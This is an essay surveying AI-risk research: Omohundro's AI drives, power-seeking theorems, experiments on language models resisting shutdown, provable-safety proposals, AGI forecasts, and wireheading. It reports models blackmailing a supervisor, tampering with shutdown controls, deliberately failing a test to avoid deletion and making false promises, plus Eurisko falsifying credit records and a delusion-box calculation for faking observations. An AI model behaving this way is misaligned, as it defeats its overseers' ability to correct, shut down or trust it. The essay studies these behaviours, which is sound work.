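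Omohundro suggested adding "prosocial terms" to the utility function, such as the penalty in the table. But a fixed penalty deters resistance only while the machine has little to gain from it. When the horizon is ten times as long, resisting is again the higher-utility choice, so designers would have to know in advance how much the machine could ever gain.

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has less to gain from conflict and more from cooperation, as the row with the 40% chance illustrates. The chess robot should resist only if its chance of success is better than the chance that the engineer leaves it on anyway. If the engineer credibly promises to keep cooperative robots running 80% of the time, resistance has to work more than 80% of the time to be worthwhile. Such promises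 don't help in the worst case, when a machine is nearly certain to win, because it gains little from any bargain.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a more basic objection: a chess program searches only chess moves, and giving it a wider range of actions assumes what is in dispute. Someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. The objection is correct about chess programs. But Omohundro started from the pressure to build machines that act in the world, and companies now sell AI agents that can run commands and edit files. The objection therefore limits his conclusion to machines that can act in the world.

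In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examined what else the argument must assume. A machine may have many final goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on might help one of them while harming the rest. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that the machine may be about to cause a disaster it has overlooked, and a machine that cares about disasters should then prefer to stop. The chess robot has no such reason to stop, because it is certain that only wins matter. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on designers giving machines at least some concern for people. He thinks a modest amount would be enough, noting that his dog often disobeys him but will not eat him. Omohundro thought designers would have to take great care to achieve even that.

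Another approach is to stop the machine from comparing long futures with short ones. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The agents did almost as well as possible for any given run length. A chess robot of this kind would never weigh 3,000 wins against 5,400. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much, since it will pass up a longer run half the time, however many coins it could have collected.

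### Must a capable machine maximize expected utility?

Omohundro had presented the chess robot at the first AGI Conference, in Memphis in March 2008, in a talk on his paper "The Basic AI Drives". According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave a different reason there for expecting machines to be rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every trip without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such preferences. Omohundro argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would look for and remove all such weaknesses until it behaved as an expected-utility maximizer.

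The argument in the 2014 paper relies more on designers wanting consistent decisions, as those of a missile defense system plainly do. This is an improvement because it does not require a machine that rewrites itself. The paper also includes the formula for rational action, an estimate of how much computation it requires, a discussion of deliberately harmful systems, and a remedy. The abstract of a 2012 paper shows that Omohundro had already covered the effects of limited computing power and outlined the remedy.

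Bales took apart the argument from exploitation. An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility when its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: it can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing in the same chance of some third option does not reverse a preference.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, a good enough chance of A is worth a small risk of C.

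The argument requires proof that an agent that breaks any of these conditions will accept a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Nobody has shown this for continuity. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% or 0.0001% risk. Each penny removes a risk, so the agent is not certain to end up worse off, though its choices may look foolish.

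Bales also doubted that advanced AIs would avoid all exploitation. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, yet boards survive in highly competitive markets. An inconsistency does damage only if somebody can exploit it, and removing every inconsistency takes effort that could go into something more useful. He concluded that competition may push AGIs toward expected-utility maximization without making them perfect maximizers.

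His last point, that any behavior maximizes some utility function, is more troublesome for Omohundro. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap that for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. This seemingly irrational agent is a perfect maximizer if it wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. So we can't predict what a machine will do from the theorem alone. The chess robot is dangerous because its goal has no upper limit and leaves out everything except chess.

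The drives do not depend on the theorem. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the observation that a machine can't play chess when it is turned off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic easily, while people at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to argue. This shorter argument is more robust because it requires only that the machine can foresee the effects of being turned off and acts on its goal. It still assumes that the machine has no other goal that matters more.

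### The theorems on power

Later researchers tried to find out how many goals lead to such drives. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. It defined a state's power as roughly the best result the agent can get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been off since the start stays in one state forever, and its average reward is ½. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one and averages ⅔. With three to choose from, it averages ¾. If "off" is one of four states the agent could end up in, it is the best of the four for only a quarter of the possible reward assignments. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when one action leads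 to a copy of every option available after another action, plus others, most reward functions favor the action with more options.

This would support Omohundro's claim about "most simple utility functions" if designers picked the function at random, but they don't. The theorem is also about perfect maximizers, whereas AI companies build their systems by training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not generally optimize the reward used to train them. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the result to trained agents by assuming that training leaves every reward function that fits the training data equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible because trained systems generalize. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included no albino snakes.

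Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, dropped the assumptions about rewards and considered agents that maximize any utility function over final outcomes. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concluded that the claim often fails to predict what an agent will do, because many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This fits Shulman's analysis, though their arguments differ.

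### What language models do when someone tries to stop them

Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, so an experiment on one tests Omohundro's argument only indirectly. The experiment can show whether the behavior he predicted occurs, but to show whether it occurs for the reason he gave, researchers also have to vary what the model would gain from it.

The best-known early result came in 2025 from Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

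Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. As Thorstad recounts, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance seems to have come from unclear instructions about whether the math or the shutdown took priority.

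Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closer to testing the mechanism in *Instrumental Choices*. They built seven realistic office and server tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent has to finish an analysis before the machine it runs on is retired, and can tamper with the shutdown controls to get more time. Ten models did eight versions of each task, three times per version, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases.

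The differences between versions are more informative than the total. When the approved procedure could not succeed, models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Models therefore respond to usefulness, as Omohundro's argument requires. But telling them that success was critical made no difference, which is odd for an expected-utility maximizer. Many of the shortcuts, such as moving 500 credits from another team's budget, were ways to finish a job and had nothing to do with survival.

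In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates. They had a simulated person hand an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access or report its own fault. They tested fifteen models in 142 scenarios, for a total of 6,944 episodes. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed. In about a third of the cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step and never did.

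The difference from 5.1% comes mostly from how the studies were designed. In their basic scenarios, Zhang and colleagues set eight pressures to their maximum, and they counted stalling as self-preservation. They also counted handing the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted only specific shortcuts and tried to avoid nudging the models.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the consequences the agent faced. Self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when the agent faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it faced restriction instead. On a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes if a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% if the score had no such consequence. In another pair of scenarios, a coding agent told to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10% of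 episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. This last result is close to Omohundro's idea of survival as a means to another goal, although here that goal was useful to people.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They mainly objected that artificial tests may not show how models behave in real use. The newest systems they covered dated from mid-2025.

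Together the experiments support a weaker claim than Omohundro's. Some models protect themselves, and they do it more when they have more to lose. But he called the drives universal, and a range from 4% to 64% does not look universal. He could answer that training has given some models goals that contradict the drives, which his definition allows. But then nobody can predict a machine's behavior without also knowing what goals its training gave it.

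### Building machines like a stone arch

Omohundro's Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is modeled on the way masons support a stone arch with a wooden frame until it can stand on its own. Engineers first build limited systems and prove that they are safe. They then use these systems to work out human values and forms of government in precise terms, and to construct safety proofs for more powerful successors with fewer limits. Those successors then help with the next generation.

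The first systems would have to use only specified hardware and resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement. They would also shut down if anything in their surroundings went outside narrow bounds. Omohundro had changed his mind since 2008, when he called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves, because an intelligent machine treats any barrier as a problem to solve.

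Omohundro's new confidence came from mathematics. In slides for an October 2014 talk, he noted that even a superintelligence has to obey mathematical and physical limits. He cited an estimate that a computer made of the entire visible universe could perform about 10^122 operations. A 500-bit key has about 10^150 possible values, so no machine could try them all.

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property in every case that a mathematical model covers. Omohundro mentioned the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996 after its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space, where a signed number can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers could prove that a value never exceeds this limit as long as the rocket's speed stays within a certain range. A few test flights could never give the same assurance. But if the rocket flies faster than that, the software can still fail,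 even though the proof is still valid.

Physical machines always leave some gap of this kind. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, so engineers can prove only that failure is improbable. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation on two separate units and compared the results. If each unit fails once in a million calculations, independently of the other, both fail together only once in a trillion. An intelligent adversary could make this estimate wrong by finding something that causes both to fail at once. Omohundro also gave an example from cryptography, in which one program worked out another's secret key by watching how their shared hardware behaved. In the model, the two programs were separate.

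For this reason, he wanted designers both to prove the constraints from outside and to give the machine a utility function that makes it "want" to obey them. If designers relied only on the proof, the machine would have a motive to search for places where the model is wrong. If they relied only on the utility function, it might understand the constraints differently from its designers or fail to find a way to obey them.

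A proof also cannot show that the designers picked the right property. "Shut down above 80 degrees" is easy to write in logic, but there is no agreed formal version of "do no harm". Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's doubt that provably safe AGI is feasible. Goertzel thought that any design simple enough for a proof would need an impossible amount of computing power, and that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes. The second worry seems exaggerated for a system confined to a known computer, since new physics rarely changes what existing chips do. It is more serious for a machine acting in the wider world, and Omohundro conceded that defining constraints for such settings would probably require intelligent systems.

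He still held this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where he and the physicist Max Tegmark called it the only path to guaranteed control of AGI. They proposed that even an AI whose workings nobody understands should have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, which other software could check. They expected AI to make such proofs routine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides the task among a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI or its output against both. Where a full proof is out of reach, the verifier can give a weaker numerical guarantee, such as a bound on the probability of harm. Better theorem proving makes verification easier, but it does not show whether the world model is accurate.

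Even a perfect proof that one machine is safe would not prevent others from being harmful. Omohundro listed seven kinds of harmful system, from "sloppy" ones that were well intended but badly designed to "sadoprolific" ones built to create other systems and thwart them, and he noted that a small change to a safe system's utility function could produce most of them. Without safety limits, harmful systems would also use their resources more efficiently, so safe systems would need more resources to keep up. He compared the problem to forest fires, which are easy to put out early and very hard to contain later. Stopping harmful systems early would require pervasive surveillance, and he hoped that software could watch for precisely defined dangers while provably keeping everything else private. If a harmful system escaped anyway, the defenders would need some multiple of its resources to overcome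 it, and he did not know how large a multiple.

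## Could anyone predict when AGI would come?

Omohundro expected very powerful autonomous systems within about ten years. In the next paper in the JETAI issue, Armstrong and colleagues give reasons to distrust any such date. They describe a way to judge a prediction about AI before anyone can know whether it is true, and apply it to five famous examples, including Omohundro's argument about drives.

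### Taking a prediction apart

They counted a statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false. A timeline gives a date or an outcome, like Alan Turing's estimate that machines would pass his conversational test 30% of the time by 2000. A scenario describes what will follow if some condition holds. A plan is a claim that a method will work if somebody tries it, such as building AI through whole brain emulation. They put everything else under "issues and metastatements", which covers obstacles to AI, general claims about how AIs will behave, and arguments that AI is impossible.

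They then asked what supports the prediction. A causal model works out the result from its causes, as physics does, so a critic can check whether the causes are real. A non-causal model only extends a trend, such as Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The outside view puts AI in a class with earlier cases and assumes it will develop as they did, so the prediction depends on choosing the right class. A philosophical argument is only as strong as its premises. Expert judgement deserves weight only if experts on that kind of question tend to be right. A non-expert's judgement adds nothing to the argument given for it.

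Part of assessing a prediction is reducing it to claims that events could contradict. For example, Bruce Edmonds had shown that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance, but a machine could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

Armstrong and colleagues invented a test for trends that nobody can explain, which they called counterfactual resiliency. The tester imagines that history had gone slightly differently and considers whether the trend would have survived. Hanson had predicted the date of the next economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. But those dates could easily have been different with a different climate or less coal in Europe, so the pattern looks accidental. Moore's law does better because it's hard to think of a way to break it while technological civilization continues.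 The test depends heavily on what the tester finds easy to imagine, and Armstrong and colleagues expected others to refine it.

### Why experts should be bad at dates

The psychologist James Shanteau had compared the tasks that experts do well with those they do badly. Experts do well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who forecasts AGI is predicting a single event that has never happened, and may not live to learn whether the forecast was right. Armstrong and colleagues found that AGI forecasting clearly has only one of the favorable features on Shanteau's list, which is that people expect the forecasts to contain errors.

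They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a project will take if it needs only work and money, but not if it needs a new idea. The paper's example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since the nineteenth century. If AGI needs several such ideas, any predicted date for it should have very wide error bars.

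### The data, and a mistake in the spreadsheet

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012 for MIRI, and 95 of them gave a timeline. Excluding those after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and those that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

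They also reported that experts' predicted dates looked the same as everyone else's. This claim came from an earlier paper, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), and rested on a mistake. The researcher Katja Grace noticed that the public dataset had no column for whether someone was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction. In that column, "expert authority" could mean an expert who gave no reasons or a non-expert who relied on experts. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

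Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. AGI researchers predicted that AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, has 65 predictions instead of 95, mainly because its editors removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. For predictions made since 2000, the median date is 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers, and the gap may reflect who chooses to work on AGI more than what they know about it.

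Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, admitted the mistake but held that the main conclusion survived, because experts still disagreed widely and many of their predicted dates had passed. He was right, since a difference between two groups doesn't show that either is accurate. MIRI's *Revisions* page records a warning added to the 2012 paper in October 2017. The JETAI paper repeats the false claim. The contents page of *Risks of general artificial intelligence* links the JETAI paper to a corrigendum, but the corrigendum dates from September 2014, 20 months before Grace's post.

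### Dartmouth, Dreyfus, Searle and Omohundro

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues classed this as a plan that relied on expert judgement and the outside view. The four had often turned hard problems into simple models that worked, so they expected to do it again. The proposal was careful, divided the problem sensibly and deserved trust by the standards of the time. But it was badly wrong, because the four assumed they could formalize anything they understood informally.

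That verdict is a little harsh. The proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, which is much less than AI in a summer. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks it listed. Language models now do most of them, though they learned from examples, without needing the precise description of intelligence that the proposal relied on.

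The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in a 1965 paper, "Alchemy and AI". He had no background in computing, so his contemporaries had good reason to ignore him. But he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he gave the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. He was wrong to suggest that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the usual signs of reliability had wrongly favored Dartmouth over Dreyfus.

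Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind Searle's Chinese room, although the argument itself puts no limit on what a machine can do. The predictions were that philosophical work on the gap between symbols and meaning might help AI designers, that programs built from hand-labeled symbols would fail, and that a project using brain-like components would do better than one using ordinary computers. They counted the first two as correct because the field had moved away from symbolic programs. That supports the second but hardly the first, since researchers could have switched methods without help from philosophy. They thought it was too early to judge the third. In 2026 it looks doubtful, because the most capable systems are neural networks that run as software on ordinary digital chips. These networks borrow loosely from the brain, but Searle argued that simulating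 a brain in software is not enough.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered it nearly certain that an AI with an ordinary goal *could* develop the drives Omohundro described. But they thought the claim that most AIs *would* develop them needed further assumptions, and they used people as a counterexample, since many turn down powerful careers and avoid improving themselves. They thought his argument worked best as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves, which designers could use to explain how their own AI differs. They also counted it as evidence for the argument that its defenders had found a flaw in every objection, though this relies on the defenders' own judgment of those objections.

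### Kurzweil, step by step

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so it offers the most material for applying the scheme.

Armstrong and colleagues classified Kurzweil's book as a mix of timelines and scenarios, supported by nearly every method on their list. They also examined his expertise. He had built systems that recognize speech and text, which made him an expert on computing, but his "Law of Accelerating Returns" also covered the evolution of life, and he was not a biologist or a cosmologist.

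They then applied the counterfactual test. A meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a second Black Death could have stopped the Renaissance. If the law is true, such accidents would not change the overall pace, which contradicts much of biology and history. They rejected the law as a scientific theory, but a narrower version, that computing power keeps growing exponentially, passed the test and fell within his expertise.

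Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 could be checked directly. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements, gave nine volunteers the list in random order, and told them to accept anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 impossible to classify. About 43% were thus true or weakly true. One volunteer made nearly a third of the assessments, but averaging the results by volunteer hardly changed them. Armstrong and colleagues found the score impressive for such specific predictions. It would mean more if they had known how a well-informed person without Kurzweil's theory would have scored.

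In his own reviews, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, and then 127 of 147. "The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" took such generous marking as a sign that he was learning little from his mistakes, and advised readers to trust the trend he relied on more than his judgement.

Lastly, they looked for predictions in the fictional parts of the book, where a woman named Molly describes her life over the coming century. They found one that people will see feelings in machines and another that people and machines will get along socially in the long run. The first was easy to make. The second matters more for safety, because people control one another largely through social pressure, which may not work on a machine with alien motives.

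### Ted Goertzel's merger of narrow and strong AI

In *The path to more general artificial intelligence* (2014), Ted Goertzel compared progress in six areas of applied AI: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. Most of it had come from narrow AI, or programs built for one job. He argued that programmers now wanted software agents that could act independently in complex surroundings, and that building them would require combining narrow AI with "strong AI", roughly what other contributors called AGI. According to Müller's summary in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Goertzel expected AI to depend increasingly on contributions from strong AI for at least ten years and more likely for 25.

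Comparing six histories can show where programmers get stuck, but it offers no obvious way to arrive at an estimate of ten or 25 years. The prediction is also hard to score because he set no measure of dependence. He was right about the direction, since companies now adapt general-purpose models to coding, medicine and many other jobs for which they once built separate programs, and the agents he described are on sale. He also correctly named growing computing power and data as reasons to expect the change. His third reason, a better understanding of "the complex logic of intelligence", has held up less well, because researchers still cannot fully explain how their models work. The 25 years do not end until 2039. Someone who denies that language models are a step toward AGI could also reject the whole prediction.

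### The survey behind "50% by 2050"

The forecast for 2050 in Müller's editorial comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. It defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. For each group, the table shows the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of such AI, the median chance they gave of superintelligence following within 30 years, and the average chance they gave of an existential catastrophe.

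| Group | Replies | 50% chance by | Superintelligence within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
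| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Müller chose a cautious date, since the overall median was 2040, but he overstated the milestone. His editorial describes machines that surpass people "in nearly all respects", whereas the question was about matching a typical person in most professions.

The sample leaned toward believers in AGI. Visitors to the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and both they and the philosophy group had attended events that Müller and Bostrom helped to organize. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest thought. They also left "never" out of the averages, though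 28 people had chosen it when asked by what year the chance would reach 90%. A different audience could give very different answers. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 100 of 123 people said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

Müller and Bostrom wanted to "gauge the perception" and did not claim that the dates were well founded. Although the survey's figures are opinions, they could have given Müller a better basis for the 3% in his editorial, which he had simply supposed. Even the most-cited authors gave an 8% chance of existential catastrophe if such machines came, and multiplying that by a 50% chance that they come gives 4%.

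The respondents also chose the research approaches they thought most likely to contribute to AGI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced today's models, each got between 35% and 40%.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The evaluation group METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a METR report of November 2026, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

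Armstrong and colleagues were right to distrust expert judgement about timing, which has failed even over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worse. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecaster in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, though too low on revenue.

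The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of a result whose timing nobody could predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. Researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026.

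The advice to prefer models to intuition also has some support. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) bases its forecasts largely on METR's trend. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which is much closer to the November figure but still too slow.

Armstrong and colleagues went too far, or at least spoke too soon, when they concluded that timeline predictions contain little useful information. The median date in their original dataset was 2030, the same median that AI Futures Project reports for its forecasters, who were predicting AI better than people at every cognitive task. The match may be luck, because people had been saying for decades that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and if they keep saying so, one of these predictions will eventually be right.

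It is too early to score the forecasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, so its absence that year was the likelier outcome by their own estimate. The dates to which they gave a 50% chance are still ahead. When those dates come, people may disagree about whether the forecasts were right, because the survey didn't define "most" professions, an omission Müller and Bostrom later regretted. AI that can do most office jobs but can't nurse a patient or lay bricks might qualify on only some readings. An older poll they cite is easier to score. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2030 for AI that could pass a third-grade exam and 2045 for AI that could do Nobel-quality research. Models passed the first milestone years early, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would surely meet the second if there were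 a Nobel Prize in mathematics.

Later surveys have not converged on a date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In larger surveys by AI Impacts, the median date for a 50% chance was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom did. It defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, without help.

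In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median date for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of AGI forecasts. The panel's definition of AGI required AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had given a median of mid-2028 for a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The difference between the milestones probably doesn't explain the full 22-year gap.

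Some recent predictions would fail the first test in the 2014 paper. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will know for certain whether it came true. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. They may be right, but none of them has a track record on the question, because nobody has yet seen AGI arrive.

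## How can an agent be kept from corrupting its own goals?

In his 2008 paper on AI drives, Omohundro predicted that a rational machine would protect its goals, because if they changed, it would stop working toward its current ones. Other researchers were less confident. Animals and people often find ways to collect a reward without doing anything useful, and a machine that can edit its own software would have more opportunities to do this. Hibbard wrote about the problem in JAGI in 2012, as did Yampolskiy and Ben Goertzel, separately, in the JETAI issue.

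The problem's usual name, wireheading, comes from experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. They put an electrode into the reward area of a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that switched on the current. The rat pressed it without rest, crossed an electrified grid to get to it, and lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex until it died. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) used the word for any agent that triggers its reward directly instead of doing the things that normally earn it. His human examples include counterfeiters, who get money without producing anything of value, and students who hack a school's computers to change their grades.

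He knew of only two cases in machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. One night Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It then did nothing until morning, since doing nothing produced no errors. Another time, one of its rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so that it shared the credit for their success. In the first case the program changed its goal, and in the second it falsified the records it used to measure success. To prevent this, Lenat moved the scoring code where Eurisko could not edit it.

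### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a 2011 conference paper by Ring and Orseau, is about falsified evidence. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, one that learns to get as much reward as possible. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that contradict what it has seen. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*n*, so simpler explanations count for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful because its intelligence is unlimited, so any fault in its behavior must come from how it is defined.

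Ring and Orseau's agents choose actions by calculating the value of a history *h*, the list of everything the agent has done and observed:

*v*(*h*) = *w* × *u*(*h*) + max over *a* of Σ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*).

Here *u*(*h*) is the utility of the history so far, *w* is a weight that depends on how far ahead the agent is looking, and ρ(*o* | *ha*) is the probability of observing *o* after taking action *a*. The sum runs over all possible observations. The weakness is that *u* depends only on the history, so an agent that can change what it observes can raise its utility without changing anything else.

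A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations. Each action combines a command to the outside world with a small program that transforms the resulting observations before the agent sees them. At the start, the program leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for every minute in which its camera shows a clean floor. If it works for 100 minutes and the floor looks clean for 60 of them, it earns 60 points. If it spends the first minute programming the box to show a clean floor, it earns 99. The robot may know that the floor is dirty, but its utility function counts only what the camera shows.

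The robot may not be sure that a delusion box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and let *r* be the average reward per minute for honest work. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the reward is 1 if it works. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), so the agent will use the box once *P* is greater than 1 / (2 − *r*). For the cleaning robot, with *r* at 0.6, that is about 71%. Ring and Orseau's bound is cautious because it assumes that honest work would earn the maximum if there were no box. The threshold is much lower for a robot that can experiment by spending one minute on a test and going back to cleaning if nothing happens. It loses 0.6 points if there is no box and gains 39 if there is, so the test is worthwhile at any probability above about 1.5%.

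LessWrong's page *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with similarly arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to teach it. Ring and Orseau went further by comparing four kinds of agent.

| Agent | What raises its utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal among its observations | Yes, to set the reward to the maximum |
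| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Yes, if faking them is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently, because it learns little from its own fakes |

They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to AGI. It stays interested in the real world, but it does nothing else that people want. Because it values only what it can learn, it has no reason to clean a floor, and it might learn a great deal from experiments that kill people.

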